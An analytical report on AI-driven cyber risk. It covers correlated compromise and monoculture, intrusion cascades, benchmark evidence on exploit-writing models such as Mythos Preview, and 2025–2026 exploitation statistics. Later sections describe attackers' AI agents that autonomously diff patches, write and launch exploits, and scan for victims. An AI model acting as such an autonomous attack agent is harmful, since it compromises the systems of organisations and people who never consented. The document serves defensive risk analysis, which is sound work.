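Each system adds *p*(1−*p*) to the variance of the number compromised, and each pair adds another 2ρ*p*(1−*p*), where *p* is each system's chance of compromise and ρ is the correlation between any two. When ρ is positive, the pairs soon account for most of the variance as systems are added, because 10,000 systems form about 50 million pairs. If each of those 10,000 has a 1% chance of compromise, the average number compromised is 100. The standard deviation is about 10 when ρ is 0, 33 when ρ is 0.001 and 315 when ρ is 0.1.

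The total can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 315 around an average of 100 implies a lopsided pattern. For example, attackers might compromise no systems in about ten years out of eleven, then use a shared flaw to compromise about 1,090 in the other year. The long-run average is the same as without correlation, but someone who saw only the quiet years would badly underestimate the risk.

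*Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Bohme and Kataria, 2006) separates correlation inside a firm from correlation between firms. A malicious employee may damage many of one firm's computers without affecting any other firm, whereas a worm can hit thousands of firms at once. If claims are independent, an insurer with 10,000 clients needs reserves for only 130 claims to cover its losses in nearly every year. In the lopsided pattern, it needs reserves for about 1,090. Bohme and Kataria estimated correlations from attacks on decoy computers. Those data record how often attackers try, so they are only a rough guide to how losses cluster.

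### The argument about monoculture

Long before AI models could find software flaws, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance left most of the world's computers open to the same attacks at the same time. They called this a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. They argued that a spare computer protects its owner against a random breakdown but not against an attack that works on both machines. Worms such as Slammer spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaw.

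They proposed diversity as the remedy. The table shows how much it helps if any two systems have a correlation of 0.1 when they share a component and are independent otherwise.

| Unrelated components, each in an equal share of the 10,000 systems | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 315 |
| 2 | 223 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 33 |

The average stays at 100 in every row. Diversity makes the worst years milder, but it doesn't reduce the number of compromises in the long run.

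Schneier (2010), a co-author of the report, later expressed doubts in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, arguing that two operating systems are little better than one. The table supports this. An organisation that runs both is open to attacks on either and needs experts in both. He also objected that computers with the same software still differ in their settings, firewalls and updates. The Storm worm infected at most ten million of more than a billion possible victims, or about 1%. The correlation between two systems may therefore be much lower than a product's market share suggests.

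Geer (2005), in *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, saw only two choices: embrace monoculture, because identical machines are easier to manage consistently, or avoid it, to survive an attack. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports on a workshop about the US Air Force's plan to put nearly identical software on its desktop computers. The participants expected the plan to help against attacks on badly configured machines, which they believed were the most common kind, because experts could check one standard configuration carefully. But the plan would amplify attacks on flaws in the software itself. To counter those, they recommended adding artificial diversity, such as having each machine arrange its memory at random. An exploit then usually crashes the program instead of taking it over, although a crash can still be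 serious in a military system.

In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) also considered monoculture with automated diversity a sensible defence. Random memory positions made PHP2Shell harder to exploit, but better models could weaken this protection. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The public exploits for it worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. An AI agent that adapts its attack to each machine's settings could also reduce the protection from natural variety that Schneier was relying on.

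AI may create new monocultures too. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that an AI agent that writes a large share of the world's code may repeat the same weakness more systematically than human programmers would. Two products could then have the same flaw without sharing a component, so an inventory of their components would not reveal the link. As a remedy, Lohn suggests telling the agents to vary their designs, which would be hard to arrange among thousands of human programmers.

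### Reasons to expect a smooth rise

Several factors should make total risk rise gradually. Returns to compute diminish, some attackers get strong models months before others, and systems with different repair times pass their crossing points on different dates.

Attackers also need people to profit from a break-in. Somebody in a ransomware gang has to explore each network, decide what to lock and negotiate the payment. A gang that can handle ten victims a week will still handle only ten if a shared flaw raises the number of networks it could enter from 20 to 2,000. The attacker in the PaperCut campaign broke into hundreds of organisations but took full control of the network in only 12.

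Lohn expects such delays to last as long as people want to keep control of what their agents do. How quickly the delays disappear may depend more on attackers' willingness to delegate than on the models' abilities, and attackers could delegate sooner if they fear that their rivals are doing so. If attackers hand over one task at a time, losses should rise gradually.

The limit on people's time gives less protection against many attackers at once. A hundred gangs that all know of the same flaw could handle 1,000 victims a week between them. The limit gives no protection against an attack that needs no follow-up, such as a worm that destroys data.

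### Thresholds, queues and cascades

A long attack can go from nearly impossible to routine while a model's skill at each step improves only a little. If a model had the same chance of success at each of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack and had to complete them all, its chance of finishing would be about 3% with 90% success per step, 19% with 95% and 73% with 99%.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* fits this pattern. AISI found continued improvement on individual hacking challenges and significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Someone who tracked success at each step might have predicted the second result from the first. But attackers need to finish the attack, so a sudden rise in finished attacks matters to defenders even if they could have predicted it.

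Repair queues have a threshold as well. Suppose a team can fix ten flaws a week, with random variation in both arrivals and repair times. In the standard model of such a queue, the team has an average of nine unfixed flaws when nine arrive each week, and 99 when 9.9 arrive. At ten or more a week the backlog grows without limit, but it can grow gradually. With 11 arrivals a week it lengthens by only about one flaw a week, so the team has time to notice.

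A cascade, in which one intrusion leads to others, can be much faster. In Faghani's model, an intrusion spreads by itself through a network when

κρ(M) > δc

and dies out when κρ(M) is below δc. Here κ sets the overall strength of spread, and δc is the rate at which defenders contain compromised systems. M is a table of how easily an intrusion passes from each system to each other one. Despite the symbol, ρ(M) is not a correlation but the table's largest eigenvalue, a single number for how strongly the whole network passes intrusions on.

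Each entry in M is a connection's strength times the fraction that segmentation (barriers between parts of a network) leaves open times the receiving system's susceptibility. Susceptibility is 1 − e^(−ζB), where B is the system's backlog of known flaws and ζ controls how much each flaw matters. Longer backlogs therefore raise ρ(M), so a network can pass the threshold even if no one adds a connection.

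If every system has 20 connections of strength 0.1, κ and δc are both 1, and ζ is 0.55 (the value in Faghani's main simulations), then κρ(M) = 2(1 − e^(−0.55B)).

| Backlog per system | κρ(M) | What follows from one intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 flaw | 0.85 | About 6 or 7 compromised systems on average |
| 1.2 flaws | 0.97 | About 30 |
| 2.0 flaws | 1.33 | Can spread through much of the network |

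A 20% longer backlog makes the average outbreak more than four times larger, and a slightly larger increase takes the network past the threshold. If segmentation cut the strength of every connection by 60%, κρ(M) could never exceed 0.8 in this example, and intrusions would die out however long the backlog became.

Faghani likewise argues that segmentation can reduce the spread more than faster repair does in networks dominated by a few hubs, but his simulation gave the opposite result. He made discovery eight times faster in a network with hubs, then compared doubling repair capacity with segmentation that cut the strength of connections by 60%. Risk, weighted towards important systems, was 0.66 with faster repair, 0.83 with segmentation and 0.62 with both. Cascade size was 0.84 with no change, 0.59 with faster repair and 0.79 with segmentation.

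This is probably because the simulated network was far past its threshold. Even with both defences, attackers took fewer than three of the simulation's 70 time steps to compromise a fifth of the network, weighted by importance. A 60% cut in connection strength probably wasn't enough to bring κρ(M) below δc, whereas faster repair reduced both the first intrusions and their spread. If connections had been weaker to begin with, segmentation could easily have worked better than faster repair.

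Faghani did not calibrate his parameters to any real organisation, so a company can't use his figures to decide which defence to buy first. The threshold also depends on the assumption that backlogs change slowly compared with how fast an intrusion spreads. The threshold shows how a cascade could start suddenly, but nobody has measured how close real networks are to it.

### Did capability jump in April 2026?

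Much of the evidence for a jump in model ability comes from one Firefox test. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, announced two months after Opus 4.6, did so 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes a test of 250 attempts, five from each of 50 groups of crashes. If the 181 exploits came from that test, the success rate was 72%.

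The models started from crashes that Opus 4.6 had already discovered, so they didn't have to find the flaws themselves. The test also left out Firefox's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain an attacker who has taken over a web page. It therefore measured how well the models write exploits for a weakened target.

Almost all of Mythos Preview's 181 successes used the same two flaws, even when the researchers had told the model to start from another crash. Across this test and a version without those two flaws, it exploited four different flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6. Attackers who use the same model may also end up exploiting the same few flaws, which would make their attacks more correlated.

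How large the jump looks depends on what the researchers counted:

| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less serious crashes, from about 7,000 starting points in open-source code | 250 to 275 | 595 | Carlini and colleagues |
| Complete takeovers in the same test | 0 | 10 | Carlini and colleagues |
| Distinct Firefox flaws exploited | 1 | 4 | Anthropic |
| Successful Firefox exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 | Carlini and colleagues |
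| ExploitGym, 898 known flaws | 15 | 157 | Cheng and colleagues |
| ExploitBench, 41 known V8 flaws | 0 | 21 | Cheng and colleagues |

Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many of the less serious crashes as Opus 4.6, but produced about 90 times as many successful Firefox exploits. A pass-or-fail measure counts a nearly finished exploit as a failure, so it can stay near zero through a long period of progress and then rise quickly. If a Firefox exploit took ten equally hard steps, raising the overall success rate from 0.8% to 72% would require raising the success rate at each step from about 62% to 97%. That is still a large improvement in two months, but it looks much less like the sudden appearance of a new ability.

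Some jumps remain even when a benchmark gives partial credit. ExploitBench scores 16 separate abilities on the way to a complete exploit, and Cheng and colleagues found a "capability cliff" at the escape from V8's own sandbox. Mythos Preview escaped in over half of the cases, and no other model they tested could do so reliably. A model that always fails at one necessary step can improve at all the others without ever completing an attack. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, but academics built the benchmark and checked the results.

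Results look smoother in another of their tests, where models stole simulated money from smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency). The total stolen has doubled about every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview was roughly on that trend. But the test used only 12 exploits, so one or two valuable contracts can determine where a model falls relative to the trend.

### How far ahead of the trend?

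*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI with the security researcher Chauvin, compares the public evidence by combining about 15 security benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit writing, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

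The two models had looked nearly equal in earlier comparisons, partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview. Several benchmarks were also too easy, and a test can't show how much better one model is when both score close to the maximum. A pass-or-fail measure can therefore hide a jump at the top of its range, as well as exaggerate one at the bottom.

Epoch AI found less evidence of a jump in finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of new high- and critical-severity flaws exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing's credits probably also raised spending on such searches sharply, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In its first results for curl, whose maintainers had already used other AI tools, Mythos Preview reported one minor flaw and four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks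 Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

Mythos Preview's ability came seven months ahead of trend, which is a jump for defenders' schedules because those who expected it in November had to deal with it in April. This doesn't by itself mean that later models will improve faster. If they fall back towards the old trend, Mythos Preview will have brought one advance forward, but a lasting change in the rate of improvement would keep widening the gap from that trend.

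The blogger thezvi takes a middle view in *Claude Mythos #3*, arguing that Mythos Preview fit the trend, given the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to build larger models. Thezvi considers that renewed ability effectively a break of its own, and says the situation changed because steady progress had passed a dangerous level.

### Steady capability and bursts of exposure

Capability could also grow fairly steadily while exposure comes in bursts. Patches, leaks and model releases happen on particular days, and each can give many attackers the same opportunity. PHP2Shell exposed tens of millions of servers within a couple of days, though no new model appeared that week. This view fits the evidence better than a smooth rise or a general jump, although capability growth has not been entirely steady, since an advance in exploit writing came several months early.

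Frequent bursts can add up to a smooth total. If bursts of equal size happen at random, *n* times a year on average, the standard deviation of the yearly total is 1/√*n* of its average. That is 100% with one burst a year, 20% with 25 and 10% with 100. AI could therefore make the total smoother by making shared flaws common, but the total risk would then be much higher.

Real bursts differ greatly in size. Lohn describes the internet as a network in which a few points have many connections and most have few. A flaw in one well-connected point could do more damage than a year of ordinary bursts, so the total may stay uneven even if small bursts become routine.

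Future data could count against either view. If compromises were independent and averaged 100 a month, about 95% of months would have between 80 and 120. A month with 400, most of them through one component, would be strong evidence against a smooth rise. Analysts would have to date each compromise by when it happened rather than when it was discovered, because investigators often find many victims of one campaign at once.

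The case for jumps in total harm would weaken if completed intrusions stayed on their existing trend through several releases of much stronger models and several more exposures as large as PHP2Shell. That flaw caused few confirmed break-ins in its first weeks, which is some evidence against a jump in losses, but it was unusually hard to exploit. If intrusions spread no further in organisations with long backlogs than in those with short ones, backlogs probably matter less to cascades than Faghani's model assumes.

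If attacks rose sharply just after a model's release, across many unrelated programs and with no shared flaw, patch or leak to explain the timing, the new model would be the most likely cause. That would be evidence against the view that capability grows steadily while exposure comes in bursts. Scores that give partial credit would provide an earlier warning. If they jumped as much as the count of complete exploits, the jump could no longer be explained by the rule that only complete exploits count.

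## What the record of exploitation in 2025 and 2026 shows

The number of published software flaws has more than doubled in a year, but researchers have seen attackers use only a small fraction of them. For 2025, Hackread's *The Deadly 1%* (2026) reports about 48,000 CVEs, the numbered entries in the public catalogue of known flaws. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had counted more than 67,000 for 2026 by September, and that experts expected 96,000 by the end of the year. The French technology site Clubic reports that the total passed 100,000 by mid-November. Going from 67,000 to 100,000 in about two months would take over 16,000 new CVEs a month, compared with 10,740 in August, so either disclosure sped up again in the autumn or the two counts include different things.

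### Which flaws count as exploited

VulnCheck puts the share of flaws that are exploited at 1.4%, and Google puts it at 0.23%. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 flaws, of any age, for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared between January and June, and divides that count by the number of CVEs published in the same six months. But 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year, so they are in the numerator but not the denominator. The 1.4% is therefore a ratio between two separate counts, not the share of a single group of flaws that attackers exploited.

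Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) uses a narrower count. According to Greig, it includes only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited within the period. Google found 141 such flaws between January and August 2026.

The two can be compared more directly for 2025, because VulnCheck reports that 47.7% of the 884 flaws it added that year had 2025 identifiers.

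| Count for 2025 | Exploited flaws | Compared with 48,000 CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, flaws of any age | 884 | 1.8% |
| VulnCheck, 2025 identifiers only | About 422 | 0.9% |
| Google, disclosed and exploited in 2025 | 127 | 0.26% |

Leaving out older flaws roughly halves VulnCheck's figure, but it is still about 3.3 times Google's. The remaining gap probably comes from what each company accepts as evidence. VulnCheck gathers reports from anyone who publishes them, and in the first half of 2026, 79 sources were each the first to report at least one exploited flaw. Patchstack, which specialises in WordPress plug-ins, was first most often. Google seems to count mainly what its own analysts have observed.

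CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws is more selective than VulnCheck's. CISA adds a flaw only if it has an identifier, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws on its list against its own decoy machines, and only 12 of those were in CISA's catalogue. The security company Rapid7 counted about 40 newly exploited flaws in the second quarter of 2026. Recorded Future listed 70 for August alone, but its list includes flaws for which someone had built a working exploit, whether or not anyone had used it in an attack.

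Verizon's annual report counts breaches, so a flaw that attackers use against 400 companies could add 400 to its count but adds only one to VulnCheck's list. Verizon also examines how well organisations repair flaws that attackers already use. Tenable analysed the period of the 2026 report and found that organisations left the largest share of affected machines unrepaired when the flaws were in development tools.

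### A steady share of a growing total

The number of exploited flaws can rise even if the exploited share stays the same, because more flaws are published. If attackers exploited 1.4% of published flaws every year, they would exploit about 670 out of 48,000 but 1,400 out of 100,000. In Google's figures, the exploited share fell slightly, from about 0.26% in 2025 to about 0.23% in the first eight months of 2026, but the average number of exploited flaws rose from 10.5 a month to about 18.

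VulnCheck's share peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives 1.9% for the first half of 2025, before the fall to 1.4%. Exploitation grew much more slowly than disclosure in the first half of 2026, when the number of exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous six months and the number of CVEs by 45%. CIR Magazine's *AI drives rise in vulnerability disclosures* (2026) reports a similar gap for the second quarter, when disclosures rose by 36% and additions to CISA's catalogue by 10%.

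Clubic reported in November that the exploited share was still near 1.4%. If that figure came from a new VulnCheck measurement, attackers would have started using about 900 more flaws since June, or 200 a month, compared with 82 a month in the first half. Exploitation would then have accelerated sharply even though the percentage stayed the same. If Clubic was repeating the first-half figure, its report is not evidence about the autumn.

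The catalogue also includes many flaws that attackers may never want to exploit. ilSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* cites Google's example of about 5,000 Linux kernel entries, none of them an exploited zero-day. They make up less than 5% of the roughly 109,000 CVEs published in the 20 months Google studied, so removing them would barely change the share, though removing other low-value entries may have a larger effect.

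Some software flaws never get a CVE number. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that large cloud companies often repair flaws in their own services without requesting one. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) predicts that flaws in small programs that AI writes on demand for a single user won't get one either.

Reporting habits also affect the recorded number of exploited flaws. VulnCheck links much of the increase since 2024 to companies that began numbering flaws in WordPress plug-ins in bulk. Content management systems such as WordPress accounted for a third of the exploited flaws it recorded in the first half of 2026, a larger share than in earlier years. Some of the growth may therefore come from counting attacks that nobody used to record.

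### Zero-days month by month

Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025. Google's count includes any flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was public, even if the vendor already knew of it. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) gives an average of 11 a month for January to August 2026, with 22 in August, which leaves about 66 for January to July.

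| Period | Exploited zero-days | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 8.3 |
| 2024 | 78 | 6.5 |
| 2025 | 90 | 7.5, which Google rounds to 8 |
| January to July 2026 | About 66 | About 9.4 |
| August 2026 | 22 | 22 |

There was little sign of a trend before August. At a steady eight a month, seven months would average 56, and any total between about 41 and 71 would be unremarkable. VulnCheck's data don't show an increase either. They include 116 flaws that attackers exploited on or before the day of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with about 128 in an average half of 2025.

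August's count is harder to explain by chance. If zero-days arrived independently at an average of 9.4 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 3,000 months. However, they don't arrive independently, because one campaign may use several. Google warns that campaigns and vendors' disclosure schedules can swing the monthly numbers, ITPro reports.

Better detection could also have raised the count. A zero-day is counted only once somebody notices the attack, sometimes long after it began, and Google revises its totals when older incidents are discovered. To separate better detection from growth in exploitation, analysts would need to date each flaw by its first known use. If many of the 22 zero-days counted in August had first been exploited months earlier, that total would mostly reflect better detection.

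For now, the most likely explanation for August's count seems to be a burst on top of a small rise. August was the start of a trend if later months stayed near 20, and a burst if they returned to nine or ten. The year's total will probably be a record either way, since there were about 88 zero-days in the first eight months and only 13 more are needed to pass 2023.

Exploitation of flaws that were already public has grown faster. Subtracting zero-days from Google's total leaves about 2.5 a month in 2025 and seven a month in 2026, if both series cover the same flaws. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to turn patches and published demonstrations into exploits, because this is easier than finding new flaws. Xiao and colleagues' findings on what models could do with patches are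 consistent with that explanation, but the counts alone are not enough to establish that AI caused the increase.

The flaws that attackers use have also become more serious. In all of 2025, Google saw attackers exploit 28 flaws that it rates high-risk. In the first eight months of 2026, it saw them exploit 75, which is four times as many per month.

### Attackers who used AI

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believes attackers developed with AI. The evidence came from the code, which included an invented severity score and looked like a textbook example, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This makes AI's involvement likely, but a record of the attackers' conversation with a model would be stronger evidence. Google says the attackers planned to use the exploit widely and that its discovery may have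 prevented this. The attackers' mistakes probably also hindered them.

In November Google described exploit_agent, a system it had found on a server that the operator had left exposed. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw, writes an exploit and runs it. Google called this the first time it had seen attackers automate the whole process without a human. The evidence for AI's role is unusually direct, because the server held the system itself and a configuration file that labelled the keys for its language models as being for automatic exploitation.

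The server also held stolen data, but the evidence for successful attacks by exploit_agent is weaker. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google gave no number of victims and didn't establish that any particular exploit written by the system was used to obtain the data. The operator also had scripts for guessing passwords, so they could have got in without an exploit. The flaws exploit_agent looked for already had patches, so this is a case of faster n-day exploitation and gives little evidence that criminals' models are finding zero-days.

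Google also cites the PaperCut campaign, according to Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026), and there the harm is much clearer.

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found a campaign in which a Chinese-speaking attacker directed an AI agent through the messaging app Telegram. The agent, which used a DeepSeek model, searched for vulnerable machines, fetched exploit tools and started attacks by itself. But the confirmed damage came from flaws the attacker exploited by hand.

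SiliconANGLE also reports that a North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to a model to analyse flaws and check exploits. Records of prompts are good evidence that attackers are trying to use AI this way, but they don't show how many of the exploits worked. Many published exploits don't work, so counting them would exaggerate what attackers can do. After PHP released its patches in October, hundreds of supposed exploits for the two flaws appeared online but did nothing, and researchers had to check each one.

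AI also speeds up attacks that don't depend on a software flaw. CyberInsider describes a criminal who used several AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours. Patches don't stop someone from logging in with a stolen password, so such cases are poor evidence about the race between exploitation and repair. Some campaigns combine deception with software exploits. CERT-EU, which protects the computer systems of EU institutions, reports that North Korea's Lazarus group used fake job offers together with a Windows zero-day.

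Stolen logins can also give attackers more compute. Google's incident responders, Mandiant, handled several cases in 2026 in which intruders used a victim's cloud account to run language models. In the worst cases the fraudulent charges reached $1 million, which is most of what OpenAI spent on its October search of the Linux kernel. An attacker who steals compute can keep using it until the victim notices, whatever the attacker's own budget. Nobody has shown that the thieves used these accounts to search for flaws, and some of them resold the access.

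### Do attackers prefer flaws that AI found?

VulnCheck looked at 1,061 published flaws that defenders and researchers had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. VulnCheck considers this roughly equal to the 1.4% exploitation rate for all flaws and concludes that attackers are no more likely to exploit flaws found with AI.

However, the two percentages measure different things. The 1.3% is the share of one group of flaws that attackers exploited, while the 1.4% also counts exploited older flaws that are missing from its denominator. By the end of June, attackers had exploited roughly 0.5% to 1% of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026, judging by the ages of VulnCheck's 495 flaws. So they may have exploited AI-found flaws somewhat more often than others. But the 1.3% is based on only 14 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%, and VulnCheck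 could still be right.

One plausible reason for a difference is that, according to Google, half of the flaws it identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run code on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this is largely because researchers often point their AI agents at important infrastructure. In one case, Hacktron's AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups joined within a week. The only known use of AI in that case was by defenders.

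### Are defenders ahead, or is the harm late?

An editorial in the Times Leader cites the low share of flaws exploited as a reason for guarded optimism. Many of the flaws had existed for years, finding them lets vendors fix them, and criminals have had little widespread success with AI so far. VulnCheck agrees that, for now, giving defenders stronger models is more likely to help them than to help attackers, and calls the effect of AI on exploitation "real but modest".

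The other reading is that much of the harm hasn't happened yet or hasn't been discovered. About 30% of the flaws VulnCheck lists as exploited had been public for more than a year before anyone saw an attack. Far fewer flaws were disclosed in the years those came from, so this figure probably understates the delay. If attackers take as long with flaws disclosed in 2026, most of the evidence will appear in 2027 or later.

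Delay can't explain everything, though. To compare flaws at the same age, VulnCheck also counted only those that attackers had exploited within 31 days of publication. There were about 200 in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. If attackers had begun to exploit new flaws in much greater numbers, this figure should have risen first. The 2026 count ends in June, before PaperCut, the August zero-days and most of the autumn's disclosures.

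Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the small rise in zero-days has two possible explanations. AI may not yet be good enough to find many important zero-days, or governments and exploit brokers may be finding large numbers of them and using them quietly. He thinks the second explanation is less likely, because so many researchers are searching with AI that they would probably find the same flaws. The first explanation is now hard to believe of the best models, given what OpenAI's agents found in Linux, but most attackers may not have had models that good.

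An exploit that a government saves for a war would not appear in any of these counts until somebody used it. The number of known attacks could also rise while the real number stays the same, if attackers switch from manual work that is harder to detect to AI agents. Google finds that current AI attack tools generate a lot of traffic and leave recognisable traces of code, which makes them easier to catch.

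### Overload, crossing and jumps in the data

The figures support the prediction that flaws would be reported faster than they were fixed. Rapid7 counted 8,539 new high- and critical-severity flaws in the second quarter of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier. According to the Times Leader, one study found that companies had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and many organisations still take 30 to 60 days to fix critical ones. A CISA directive now recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days. At least up to June, though, the data don't show that this overload led to a matching rise in exploitation.

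The growth in n-day exploitation and VulnCheck's shorter times from publication to attack both suggest that attackers are getting faster, but dating the crossing point also requires repair times for the same systems. A flat number of early exploits is evidence against most systems having reached that point in early 2026, though some slow-to-patch systems may have.

Jumps are even harder to test for with counts of flaws. A flaw that attackers tried on a single server counts as much as either of PaperCut's two flaws, which one campaign used against 395 organisations. *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* (Schneier, 2025) describes a framework by Jason Healey and Tarang Jain that separates threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, and relies on trends more than on single figures. In July 2025 Healey and Jain found improvement in threats and vulnerabilities but not yet in consequences. Nearly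 all the figures from 2026 also concern the first two. To see whether losses jump, analysts would need monthly victim counts that identify the flaw behind each intrusion.
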